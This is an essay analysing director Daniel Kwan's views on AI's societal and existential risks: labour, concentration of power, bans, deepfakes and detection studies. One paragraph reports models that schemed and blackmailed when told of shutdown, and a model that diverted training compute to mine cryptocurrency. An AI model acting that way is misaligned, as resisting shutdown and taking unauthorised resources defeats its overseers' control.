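# Daniel Kwan's public views on existential and societal risk from AI

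## From social media to ChatGPT: how Kwan's concern grew, 2020 to 2024

Daniel Kwan is an American film director, screenwriter and producer. He works mostly with Daniel Scheinert, whom he met as a student at Emerson College, and the two sign their films as Daniels. Their best-known feature, *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022), follows a laundromat owner through parallel universes. It won seven Academy Awards, and Kwan shared those for Best Picture, Best Director and Best Original Screenplay. In 2026 he was one of five producers of *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary about AI by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Kwan is not a computer scientist, and he knew little about AI when that project began. People listen to him on AI because the Oscars gave him a large audience, the documentary put him in contact with people who build AI and with their critics, and AI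 can already partly imitate film-making. Because he is a layman, his views on incentives and on what the public understands deserve more weight than a technical forecast from him would.

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video after training on large amounts of existing material. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and several companies are openly trying to build one. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to and including extinction. Existential risk is the narrower risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A collapse of paid work across whole industries could be catastrophic without being existential, and much of what worried Kwan up to 2024 was closer to that kind of harm than to extinction.

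### The algorithm as patron and rival

Kwan owes his career to the kind of software he came to distrust. A recommendation algorithm ranks posts or videos for each user by how likely that user is to watch, click or reply, and a platform funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay. In *The One with Daniels* (2023), an episode of the screenwriting podcast Scriptnotes, Kwan recalled trying for eight months to reach the front page of the video site Vimeo, then getting there by accident with a test clip he had made with Scheinert. He sums up their partnership by saying, "The algorithm gave us an arranged marriage." They made more clips, someone in London offered them $12,000 for a music video, and Kwan quit his job as a low-level designer at DreamWorks Animation.

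The two began writing *Everything Everywhere All at Once* in 2016. Kwan told the *Los Angeles Times*, in an interview quoted by The Mary Sue, that they were then moving from "techno optimism to this techno terror", and that the film was an attempt to grapple with the chaos. Shortly before its release in March 2022, he said in /Film's *The Daniels Know That Being On The Internet Is Like Everything Everywhere* that a film takes years to make while the internet turns over in milliseconds, so "our stories are kind of failing to keep up". He talks about the internet throughout that interview but doesn't mention AI.

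These older remarks are useful because nearly everything else Kwan has said about how he became concerned about AI dates from March 2026, when he was promoting a film on the subject and may have tidied the story in hindsight. The 2022 interview predates ChatGPT by eight months, so at least his unease about technology wasn't added later. That unease also seems to predate 2020, the year in which his own account usually starts.

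Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future* (2026) has the fullest version of that retelling. Kwan says there that a storyteller's job is to reach the "messy humanity" of an audience, and that every story now has to pass through algorithms first. He realised he would be "in constant competition with this technology". His concern seems partly self-interested, since a director can lose viewers to a feed, but teachers and newspaper editors also compete for attention and could make the same complaint.

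*The Social Dilemma*, Jeff Orlowski's 2020 Netflix documentary about the harms of social media, shaped Kwan's concern, particularly through Tristan Harris, who appears in it. Harris sold a start-up to Google in 2011, worked there for some years and left. He and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises how companies deploy social media and AI. Kwan and his producing partner Jonathan Wang began following its podcast. In the center's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* (2026), Wang says he listened to hundreds of hours of Harris and Raskin during the pandemic.

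Kwan took from the same podcast an idea that runs through most of what he has said since. A guest, Daniel Schmachtenberger, argued that the world's crises make one another worse, and that people can't solve any of them unless they can communicate and coordinate. Kwan said in 2026 that this had stuck with him for "four or five years", which would put it in 2021 or 2022. So he had a view about why societies fail to handle things like AI before he had much of a view about AI itself, and he fitted the technology into that view when it arrived.

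### From an essay to a film project

Kwan first took notice of large language models through an essay by Meghan O'Gieblyn about what they could do. He named the essay in Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc* (2026) when asked when he first saw that AI was no longer just science fiction. Large language models learn statistical patterns from a vast body of text and generate new text by predicting what comes next. Kwan was interested that pattern recognition could produce coherent paragraphs, though he adds that the results were still flawed.

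He does not give the title. The most likely candidate is "Babel", which O'Gieblyn lists among her essays and which the magazine n+1 published in summer 2021. The excerpts in Language Hat's *Babel* show that the essay is about GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In them, O'Gieblyn repeats a friend's description of GPT-3 as "autocomplete on crack". She also describes writers who dismissed it as derivative and insisted that originality needed something human, but could not say what. The topic and date both fit Kwan's description, but this is an inference, and O'Gieblyn has written a good deal elsewhere, including a column for *Wired*.

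The film-makers' first meeting with Harris and Raskin came next. By Wang's account, it happened during the run of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, around a screening at the Castro Theatre in San Francisco, which probably means spring 2022. Wang had contacted Raskin, and he describes a typical Hollywood meeting between people who admire each other's work. They talked about technology and culture, and nobody proposed a film. Wang remembers sensing a weight on the two campaigners, who had by then been looking beyond social media to AI.

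OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Kwan calls it a "little nuclear bomb that went off across the internet". GPT-3 had existed for two years but had impressed mainly people who follow AI, whereas anyone could type a question into ChatGPT. Kwan had read about the earlier technology, so he was struck less by a machine's ability to write than by the whole public encountering one at once, without preparation.

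Kwan told Focus Features that "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" got in touch in the week after the Oscars of 12 March 2023 and asked what he and Wang knew about AI. Wang remembers Kwan's reaction: "I hope they're not asking us to help save the world." The approach led to the documentary.

Kwan has told this story in slightly different orders. In one version, social media leads him to Harris, who leads him to AI. In another, the essay comes first and the conversation with Harris and Raskin follows "a year later". On the podcast, he reminds the two men that they reached out "not too long after ChatGPT came out". These versions are broadly consistent if the guys from Silicon Valley were Harris and Raskin, which the podcast all but confirms, and if Kwan sometimes merges a general conversation in 2022, which Wang had sought, with an urgent one in March 2023, which Harris and Raskin sought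 some fifteen weeks after ChatGPT's release. "A year later" fits the 2022 conversation if he read "Babel" when it was published, and the 2023 one if he read it in 2022. Either way, he distrusted social media first, then grew curious about language models, and then became alarmed.

Kwan's alarm was about people more than machines. He says he learned from Harris and Raskin that companies were building and deploying AI fast and that "there was no plan. There were no adults in the room." Taken literally, this is an overstatement, since the European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021, China had brought in binding rules on AI-generated content in January 2023, and the leading companies employed safety researchers. But the European act did not become law until 2024, and the United States, home of OpenAI and its main rivals, had no federal law written for systems like ChatGPT. The phrase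 was therefore roughly accurate as a layman's description of who was in charge there. Kwan also formed this impression largely through two campaigners who already held that view.

Harris and Raskin went to film-makers because they thought AI needed its own version of *The Day After*, as they had been saying since their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*. More than a hundred million Americans watched that 1983 television film about nuclear war, and it left President Reagan greatly depressed, according to his diary. Harris acknowledges that the film did not bring about disarmament by itself. Kwan came away persuaded that clarity was what was missing. He and Wang were free to choose their next project, and they decided to use it to put "as many eyes on this issue as possible", without knowing yet whether it would be a documentary or a drama. They recruited people from the team behind *Navalny*, Roher's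 Oscar-winning documentary, whom they had met on the awards circuit.

Harris recalls that they meant to finish the documentary in nine months, but it took two and a half years. Wang admits that the producers initially wanted the advantage of being "first to market". They later blamed the same pressure for the behaviour of AI companies.

### The SXSW keynote and the argument about work

A year into the project, in March 2024, Kwan and Scheinert gave a keynote at South by Southwest (SXSW), the film, music and technology festival in Austin, Texas. The talk was officially about how they had made their Oscar-winning film. In an advance description quoted in Emerson College's *Emersonians Will Be Everywhere All at Once at SXSW 2024* (2024), they warned that they had run out of new things to say about the film and would probably digress into the climate crisis, "the collapse of consensus truth"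 and the rise of AI. Festival crowds had already been booing all week when clips shown before the screenings praised AI, according to No Film School's *Daniels Talks AI* (2024).

Kwan said he was "really terrified" by how fast AI was entering every part of life, according to Sumability's *Daniels duo voices AI anxiety and algorithm alarms at SXSW*, a short news summary. He focused on work, saying that people were "chasing AI" to keep ahead of something they knew could replace them, and that employers and employees no longer expected to stay together for long.

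The summary paraphrases his remarks in a few lines, so the links between them are partly inference, but together they make a recognisable argument. If an employer has no lasting commitment to an employee, she cannot count on help when software takes over part of her job. It is sensible for her to learn the software and become the person who uses it, and her colleagues reason the same way. Once they have all learned it, none has an edge, and an hour of their work may earn less than before because the software supplies much of the skill. On this view, work can lose value even where the jobs survive, and the process is hard to stop because each person in it is acting reasonably.

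Wang has an example of such a loss from filmmaking. He told Focus Features that he once gave an AI system two still images and asked for fifteen seconds of film to join them. The first showed a man surrounded by people in a casino, and the second showed the same man from above, with everyone else beaten up on the floor. The system produced a low-angle shot of a punch and a tracking shot of someone being thrown into a table, and gave the lead what Wang recognised as the face of the martial-arts actor Donnie Yen. A production normally pays a director, a cinematographer, a fight choreographer and a casting director to make those choices. Wang thought the result imperfect but "pretty good", and said it worried him for reasons beyond the lost income.

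Kwan's own career supports part of the obvious counterargument. He and Scheinert told the same SXSW audience that they made their money early on by "chasing the algorithm" on YouTube and in commercials, and it went very well for them. New tools often enlarge a market, and people who adopt them early can end up with better work than they had. Whether AI lowers the value of film or other work depends on how much more of it people want once it is cheap, and on who keeps the savings. Kwan's argument doesn't settle that. It is stronger on bargaining power, since a worker with no long-term tie to an employer is badly placed to claim a share of the savings, however large they are. Kwan and Scheinert were also exceptions, because a great many others chased the algorithm and got nothing, and keynote audiences don't hear from them.

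Scheinert advised the audience to think hard about why they used AI, and whether it improved their lives or only made money for billionaires. This falls well short of telling people to give up AI. It is also advice to individuals, and if each person adopts AI because others have, someone more scrupulous mostly ends up at a disadvantage. Kwan later put his effort into collective responses, including the Creators Coalition on AI.

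He has kept returning to the difference between what a person is worth and what the economy will pay for. At SXSW two years later, he urged people whose favourite activity has no "use for the GDP" to nurture it anyway, according to No Film School's *Daniel Kwan Spent 3 Years Staring into the AI Abyss* (2026). This advice addresses the loss of meaning that people may feel when software does their job, but not the loss of wages.

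### Social media as "baby AI"

Kwan connects his concerns about social media and AI. "Social media is sort of like the baby AI," he told Den of Geek. "That was our first contact with it." This is partly true, because the software that ranks a feed uses machine learning to meet a target set by its owners. Social networks sell advertising, so their owners want engagement. Outraged posts hold people's attention longer than thoughtful ones, so the system shows them more outrage, even though no engineer asked for it.

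Kwan says that many of the people who build AI have the best intentions, but that an incentive structure that rewards speed and growth is "taking a neutral technology and turning it into an extractive one". He concludes that the public should not trust the big technology companies as they stand. Harris gives the example of Instagram's founders, who were his friends at Stanford and, he says, never meant to harm anyone.

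The comparison is most useful here because it directs attention to how a company earns money rather than what its founders say they hope for. Kwan's favourite example of good technology supports this point. Audrey Tang, a former hacker who became Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, built online platforms whose algorithms search for where people's opinions overlap. These platforms sort opinions much as a social media feed does, but with a different target and, by Kwan's account, the opposite effect on public life.

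It also yielded a fairly specific prediction, that companies that had competed for people's attention would now compete for their affection, through software that talks like a friend. Ted Tremper, another producer of the documentary, remembers Kwan calling to strongly recommend *The AI Dilemma*. Kwan explained that social media had been a race to the bottom of the brain stem, and that AI would be a "race to intimacy".

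The evidence behind the comparison is thin on how much harm social media did. Harris made the boldest claim, telling Den of Geek that social media created "the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime". He cites no study there, and he attributes the trend to social media when researchers still dispute how much of the rise in anxiety and depression among the young comes from it and how much from other changes in the same years. Kwan himself charges that the platforms concentrated power and resources, and that they get between a storyteller and an audience. His point about incentives would still hold if the average effect on mental health turned out to be small, but it would be much less urgent, because the reason to fear a repeat is that the first time went badly.

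The comparison between social media and AI weakens as AI becomes less like a social media feed. Social networks are free and sell their users' attention, while many people pay for AI; Tremper reminded the 2026 SXSW audience that their twenty dollars a month gave them some power over the companies. A business that charges for work has less reason to keep people scrolling and more reason to make its product a substitute for paid staff. We can learn little about that from the history of social media, which was Kwan's main example in 2024. He partly concedes this when he says that AI was going to touch "every industry", well beyond storytelling.

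Harris now fears AI acting on its own, which a social media feed does not do. He cites models that schemed and blackmailed when told of an impending shutdown, and a model at the Chinese company Alibaba that began during training, without being asked, to divert computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Better incentives might make companies more careful about such behaviour, but incentives would not explain why it arises, and "neutral technology" is a poor description of a system that does this unprompted. Existential risk in the strict sense comes mostly from AI acting on its own, for which social media offers no precedent. Harris says that at Google in 2013 he did not take the risks of AGI seriously, and thought of AGI as rather mystical, because he was worried about social media.

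## Concentration of power and the case against a ban, from the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, Kwan had gone from warning people about AI to organising them. The Creators Coalition on AI launched that December with 18 founders from film, television and other media and more than 500 signatories, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026). In HitRecord's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a fellow founder, credits Kwan with sparking it. In January 2026 the two recorded a long conversation to answer questions and complaints about the new group. The transcript, HitRecord's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*, is probably the best single source for how Kwan thinks AI could concentrate power. The danger he describes there would arise if companies simply behaved as other technology companies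 have before, even if AI did nothing on its own.

### The default path

Kwan calls this danger the "default path", meaning what happens if nobody coordinates and technology companies set the terms. A company releases a product that is cheap, convenient and often very good, and people flock to it. Older businesses that follow labour rules or pay for skilled staff lose customers, so the protections weaken without anyone repealing them. Eventually the company holds so much of the market that nobody can compete, and it dictates terms to everyone who depends on it. People get the benefits early, and by the time most of the harms appear, they can no longer refuse.

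His main example is Uber, which he remembers loving when it was new and cheap. Now, he says, riders pay more for worse driving, drivers earn low wages, and the technology company takes much of the difference. Gordon-Levitt adds that he recently paid about $90 for a ride home from the airport, and the driver said he was getting $30 of it. Kwan sees the same pattern in what Spotify did to musicians and Airbnb did to housing. More hesitantly, he also sees it in streaming, where he thinks Hollywood followed the technology companies' model and devalued its own films.

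Gordon-Levitt agrees that Uber exploits its drivers, but he points out that the taxi trade was itself protectionist and sometimes corrupt, and finds it debatable whether the world was better before. His case is stronger than he makes it. In New York, every yellow cab needed one of a limited number of permits, called medallions, which sold for over a million dollars each at their peak. Many American taxi drivers had also been independent contractors for decades, leasing their cabs by the shift, so they lacked much of the protection that Kwan attributes to them. Uber broke up a business in which power was already concentrated, though among local permit owners rather than in one global company.

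Kwan's example is more accurate on prices. Uber spent years selling rides below cost with its investors' money, and fares rose afterwards. It is less clear that AI will follow, because AI companies may not be able to capture the market. Several companies sell broadly similar models, and others release models that anyone can download and run, so a customer who dislikes a price rise can often switch. But very few companies can afford to train the strongest models. The default path is a good guide to AI if that cost keeps rising and the downloadable models fall too far behind to be a substitute, but a much worse one if they keep up.

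The fear of concentrated power extends beyond Hollywood. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the General Assembly that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

### "Democratization" without distribution

Some critics suspected the coalition of being a club of famous people trying to keep newcomers out. Two young people with no money might soon be able to make something that looks like a blockbuster, and Gordon-Levitt says he hopes they succeed. Kwan, repeating a point he heard from someone else, replies that "democratizing" a tool without distributing the power and the wealth would leave very few people able to earn a living.

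Kwan leaves out a few steps that his argument needs. If anyone can make an expensive-looking film, there will be many more films, but viewers will have no more time to watch them. The average film will then earn less, and so will the people whose skills used to be scarce. The company that owns the tool collects a fee for every attempt, successful or not, and the platform that recommends films to viewers takes a share. Kwan adds that work would move from an industry with some of the country's strongest unions to one with hardly any protection. At SXSW in 2024 he had worried about what people's work would be worth, and he was now also asking who would own what replaced it.

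Most people would not necessarily be worse off overall, since they are viewers as well as workers, and many would enjoy making films they could never have afforded. In Book and Film Globe's *At Sundance, Filmmaking and the Festival Contemplate Apocalypse and Rebirth Collide*, Kwan himself credits affordable software for cutting figures out of footage and filling in missing frames with helping him start realising his ideas in high school. Gordon-Levitt gives the example of YouTube, which pays creators about half of the advertising revenue from their videos. He considers that share fair, but YouTube's contract also lets its owner, Google, train AI on what they upload. YouTube therefore shares the wealth fairly widely while keeping the power to set the terms, and Kwan is right to treat the distribution of wealth and the distribution of power as separate problems.

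He gave a more hopeful version at the Sundance Film Festival later that month. Film crews often work 14 to 16 hours a day, and he thinks AI could give them something closer to a nine-to-five job if they can "fight to redistribute the efficiencies". He says the gains will go to the top by default. Whether the hours saved become free time or redundancies depends on a crew's bargaining power.

Kwan wants AI companies to help support workers who lose their jobs anyway, through "some sort of automation tax" that would go toward transition and retraining funds. He argues that the companies bear some responsibility for the results because they are openly building software to replace paid work. Gordon-Levitt doubts that for-profit businesses will ever pay voluntarily, and Kwan concedes that "it's on us to force them to contribute."

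This was only a sketch, with no rate and no definition of automation. The definition is the hard part, because a company that stops hiring leaves no displaced worker to count. Politicians have since proposed several ways to raise the money. According to Fortune (2026), Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise tax and different tax treatment for data centres, and Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them. That comes closest to Kwan's argument, because it would redistribute ownership as well as income. An op-ed posted by Rep. Casar's office proposes adjusting the tax rate until AI no longer raises unemployment, which avoids the need to count displaced workers.

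Some people in the AI industry agree with at least the aim. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for a tax on AI companies to support displaced workers, though also without naming a rate, according to *Anthropic Proposes Tax On AI Companies To Fund Worker Displacement Programs*. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who shared a Sundance panel with Kwan, lists a smooth transition for these workers as common ground between Hollywood and AI developers. But in *Why Hollywood Worries About AI*, Ng mentions retraining, not a tax, and doesn't answer Kwan on concentration of power.

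### The arms race and Washington

A tax needs a legislature to pass it, and Kwan told Gordon-Levitt that "we can't rely on federal government". His reason is the AI arms race, in which companies and nations compete for supremacy and so have an incentive to release AI as fast as possible. He doesn't spell out the connection, but presumably a government that fears losing to China will think any rule that slows American companies helps China.

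Gordon-Levitt called the geopolitical race "a bit of sleight of hand" and more of an excuse for businesses to make money and consolidate power. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, likewise dismisses the China argument as a "canard". Kwan answered Gordon-Levitt with "Exactly" but then carried on as though the race were real. If the race is mostly a pretext, voters could reject it and Congress could regulate immediately. If it is real, even a well-meaning government will hesitate to act alone, so rivals would need to reach an agreement. Kwan leans towards the second view, since he wants people in Singapore, Australia, Indonesia and elsewhere to press their leaders for global coordination. Tristan Harris went further in March, telling Den of Geek that international limits on uncontrollable AI were possible because neither President Xi nor President Trump wants to lose control to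 it.

Later events have supported Harris's optimism more than one might have expected. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), so the race did not prevent the two governments from talking. But a dialogue doesn't oblige any company to slow down, and Washington was hardly ready to impose that at home. That same month Nolan (2026), in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*, described technology leaders as split over who should regulate advanced AI, and the Trump administration and its allies as stoking a culture war. Kwan's advice not to rely on the federal government still looks sound, though only partly because of the race.

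On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No leading company could risk that if the race were as tight as people often describe it. However, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. This is presumably because Anthropic's rivals keep working and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime. The estimate comes from a forecasting model and doesn't cover whether the extra weeks will make Anthropic's next system safer. Still, it supports Kwan's view that one company's good intentions can't do much while everyone's incentives stay the same.

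Kwan blames incentives more than individuals, so he can distrust big tech and still like many people who work in it. He told Den of Geek that big tech has "broken the social contract" and treated the world as a playground, but he also told Gordon-Levitt that some of the people he knows in the industry are watching it "in horror". He wants outside pressure to change what the companies reward, and he sees the unhappy employees as possible allies.

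### Unite, build, fight, connect

Kwan describes the coalition's strategy in four steps, though he warns that it keeps changing. First, people who make things, from unions and studios to YouTubers, should unite. Second, they should build new rules and institutions, because the existing ones predate the technology. Third, they should use lawsuits, legislation and public pressure to fight those who won't follow the rules. Finally, they should connect with other industries, learning from teachers and doctors and offering Hollywood as a model in return.

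The coalition had made some progress on the first step by January. Kwan says that it had brought the leaders of the main Hollywood guilds and unions into one room, and that about 90% of their members are ordinary working people. Some of the coalition's founders also have AI companies of their own, including the actress Natasha Lyonne. Kwan defends this by saying that Lyonne's company trains its models only on licensed material, even though this is slower and perhaps lowers quality. The defence is reasonable, but someone who sells licensed AI also stands to gain from rules that require licences.

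Kwan looks to the states for legislation, especially California, home of both Hollywood and Silicon Valley. He and Gordon-Levitt say there are "no laws" on AI, but that was not true at the time, since a California law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks took effect that month. President Trump had also signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so working through California does not entirely avoid the federal government.

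The fourth step is the most ambitious, and it persuaded Gordon-Levitt to join. Kwan argues that the technology industry will find it very hard to ignore teachers, truck drivers, doctors and film-makers if they all push at once. Scheinert's advice in 2024 lacked this collective answer, but uniting these groups may be much harder than uniting Hollywood. Truck drivers may want to keep driverless lorries off the road, while doctors may welcome software that spares them paperwork, and both groups will want cheap films. They may not agree on what the terms should be, though they can probably agree that technology companies shouldn't set all of them.

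Hollywood has not always organised as openly as Kwan hoped. He had complained to Gordon-Levitt that too many of its conversations about AI happened behind closed doors. In August 2026 the producer Kathleen Kennedy's group of Oscar winners, studio executives and Silicon Valley figures published a framework in favour of human-controlled AI after meeting in secret, according to Rushfield (2026) in *First Look*.

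### The case against a ban

The coalition's founders say their effort is "not a full rejection of AI" (quoted in downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*). This disappointed people who wanted them to demand a ban on generative AI. Kwan says he shares those people's fears and doesn't want to use the technology himself, but he thinks a ban is the wrong demand.

Kwan argues that generative AI is already here and good enough to do damage even if it never improves. He compares it to McDonald's, which changed how a whole country eats without serving especially good food. He doesn't expect a financial crash to help, because the capabilities would survive a fall in share prices, much as the internet survived the dot-com bust. He says a ban would push people into using AI underground, whereas a workable standard would let the industry reward responsible companies and penalise the rest.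 He also says that asking for a ban will "get you laughed out of the rooms" where executives make decisions. Kwan has some influence for the moment, and he would rather use it to get voice actors and visual-effects artists into those rooms.

The last of these reasons is tactical, and Kwan is better placed than most to judge it. But it doesn't account for how people outside the discussions who demand a ban can make a moderate's proposals look more attractive to those taking part. Kwan may therefore benefit from campaigners he disagrees with.

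He goes too far when he says that full bans "never work on any technology". CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, but emissions fell once the cheating came to light. Blinding laser weapons are another counterexample. Countries agreed in 1995 to prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had deployed them widely, and there is little sign that any army has done so since.

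Both bans had advantages that a ban on generative AI would lack. Only a limited number of factories made CFCs, manufacturers could switch to substitutes, and scientists could detect violations by sampling the air. The substitutes support Kwan's remark that people need a safe option. The laser ban was narrow, and armies could do without the weapon. Generative AI has many uses, and people can run copies at home undetected, so his doubts about a full ban on using it seem justified, even though his general rule is false.

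A ban on training more powerful models would be different, because training them requires enormous data centres and specialised chips. That makes it look more like CFC production than like using a chatbot at home. Such a ban would be difficult to agree on and verify, but the objection that "the technology is already here" doesn't apply, because those models don't exist yet. Kwan doesn't consider this kind of ban in the conversation, although it matters more for existential risk, which comes mainly from systems stronger than today's.

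Kwan is also open to some prohibitions. He thinks that 99% of the ways people would use generative AI would be bad for society, and he wants to say no to some of them outright. This fits his plea at SXSW, reported by No Film School, for "breaking free from this technological determinism". He accepts that the technology exists but thinks people can still decide how to use it. To an anxious listener, though, "it is here" may sound like what AI companies say, and Ng observes that leaders who present AI as unstoppable have helped to put Hollywood off it.

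### Slowing down or steering

Kwan told Gordon-Levitt that the dividing line was between those who want to "move fast and break things" and those who want to slow down and get this right, not between Hollywood and Silicon Valley. Gordon-Levitt said he bristles at talk of slowing down. He blames investors who call themselves accelerationists for a false choice between going fast and stopping, and thinks society should go fast while steering towards good solutions. Kwan readily agreed that a full stop wasn't viable and praised the disagreement as the sort of thing the coalition was for, but left it unresolved.

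Much depends on how quickly people can steer AI. Gordon-Levitt's model is the labour movement, which won limits on working hours and an end to child labour. But American workers were campaigning for an eight-hour day in the 1860s, and Congress did not pass a general law on working hours until 1938. AI companies release new models every few months. On that evidence Kwan has the stronger argument, because people need time to write rules and build institutions, and fast releases leave them less of it. Gordon-Levitt is right that extra time achieves nothing unless people use it to build something, and the small effect of Anthropic's delay suggests that slowing one company doesn't gain much time.

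Kwan and Gordon-Levitt may disagree less than they seem to. In March Kwan told the Center for Humane Technology that "we have to move yesterday", where "we" meant the public and its institutions. He wants companies to release AI more slowly and everyone else to respond faster, and Gordon-Levitt would surely accept the faster response. They still differ on whether companies should wait for the rules. Gordon-Levitt seems willing to let them keep building in the meantime. Kwan has more reason to object, because on the default path a company that gets far enough ahead will write the rules itself.

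## Deepfakes, generated content and shared truth, January 2026

Kwan has worried about shared truth since at least December 2023, when SXSW (2023) published the keynote description he wrote with Scheinert. It mentions "the collapse of consensus truth", a phrase either man could have supplied. They did not define it, but consensus truth presumably means the facts people accept even when they disagree about other things. Kowatek's *Anti-AI sentiment gets big applause at SXSW 2024* (2024), a repost of TechCrunch's report on the talk, quotes neither man on consensus truth. Kwan did talk about the stories a society tells itself, such as that a person's value is their job, and said that social media had already changed these stories for the worse. He made a fuller argument about truth in his January 2026 conversation with Gordon-Levitt.

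### "No one knows what's real"

A deepfake is a realistic generated or altered image, audio or video of something that did not happen. In HitRecord's transcript, Kwan complains that companies sell generative AI as a way to unlock people's imaginations while bad actors use the same technology "to completely alter reality". As a result, he says, "no one knows what's real anymore", and neither a society nor a business can function like that. He thinks this should be a "no-brainer" even for executives who care only about money.

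A company pays an invoice because it believes the voice on the phone, and voters can argue about what a minister should have done only if they agree on what she did. Deepfakes could damage this trust and agreement by leading people to believe false things or to stop believing true ones. That disbelief would let a guilty person dismiss genuine footage as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

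If governments won't regulate generative AI, Kwan says, "someone has to", and he wants Hollywood to be "the tip of the spear" because it still has some leverage. He wants to bargain over deepfakes and jobs at the same time as copyright, though he admits that this may be too much for one group to take on. He expects executives to settle the copyright dispute with or without his coalition, because it affects their profits. Once they do, he thinks, everyone will declare AI ethical and the anger that gives Hollywood its leverage will fade. This seems a shrewd reading of the studios, which can sue over their own films but gain little by stopping deepfakes of ordinary people.

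### How much generated content people recognise

Kwan guessed that people recognise AI slop, the low-quality generated content that fills social media feeds, "like, 50% maybe" of the time. He predicted that it would be "completely unrecognizable" by the following year.

His two figures may be closer together than they seem. Most experiments show people a mixture of real and generated material and ask which is which. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin will catch about half of the fakes but also call about half of the real material fake, so people who catch half of the fakes may not be able to tell the difference at all. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms.

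The best test of Kwan's guess took place two months before he made it. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. The participants correctly identified 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the real ones. Kwan was slightly too pessimistic, though the participants knew they were looking for fakes.

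A smaller experiment comes closer to his prediction. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people judged whether 36 clips were real or AI-generated, and were right 60% of the time. They identified 79% of the clips that software animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 made from a written description. They also mistook 36% of the real clips for AI, so they were only seven percentage points more likely to suspect a Veo 3 clip than a real one. The experiment used only six Veo 3 clips, so a different six might have given a different result.

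People do better with some still images. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 1,667 participants spotted 84.7% of the AI portraits and were about as good at recognising real photographs, although the 79 people in their sixties averaged only 65.9%. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants caught 76% of AI images on average, but the rate for individual images ranged from 32% to 99%. Results depend heavily on which pictures researchers choose, so no single percentage describes how well people recognise AI-generated content.

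People's ability to recognise AI images also depends on what the images show. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised 58% of AI images of everyday life but only 40% of those showing more sensitive, high-stakes situations. This matters for Kwan's argument about truth because a fake image of a riot can do more damage than one of a kitchen. Showing people a few labelled examples raised their detection rate for AI images from 42% to 56%.

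*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices and found that accuracy was mostly near chance. This evidence is weaker than it looks because several of the studies had fewer than ten judges, and a score of 60% from so small a group could be luck. One experiment is particularly relevant to social media, where users get no warning before each video, though it involved only 21 women. Those who knew they might be chatting with AI judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning.

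These experiments cannot settle Kwan's prediction, which extends to 2027, because they used generators from 2025 or earlier. But they suggest that, for some kinds of video, what he predicted had nearly happened already when he spoke.

### Do deepfakes weaken trust?

Xue and colleagues found no significant bias towards calling videos either real or fake, whereas one would expect a bias towards "fake" if deepfakes had made people generally cynical. Sarfraz and colleagues concluded that their viewers were biased towards assuming that clips were synthetic, but their own figures imply that viewers answered "real" slightly more often than "AI". The exception was real footage of natural scenery, which viewers took for AI about half the time. Still, people in both experiments rejected more than a third of the genuine videos. That would be a serious loss if they did the same with the evening news,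 though there they have more to go on than a silent clip.

In a study published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested fabricated scandals on 5,750 Americans. Up to half of the participants found the deepfake videos credible, but the same stories were about as credible in text or audio, and the videos did no more to change how people felt about the politician targeted. Party loyalty affected how well people recognised real clips, but not how well they recognised deepfakes. This suggests that better detection wouldn't fix every problem with consensus truth.

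Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested for the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal fake won back some support when people had only read about the scandal. These false claims largely failed when people had seen it on video, and they did not reduce general trust in the media. An earlier British experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick supports Kwan's view more strongly. Their deepfake of Barack Obama left people uncertain more often than it deceived them, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

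The evidence supports a milder claim than Kwan's. Deepfakes can mislead many people and make some of them more doubtful, but so can a false headline, and nobody has measured an effect large enough to stop a society from functioning. The main weakness of this evidence is its age, because all three teams ran their experiments before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence. Video may not protect against the liar's dividend once everybody knows how easy it is to fake.

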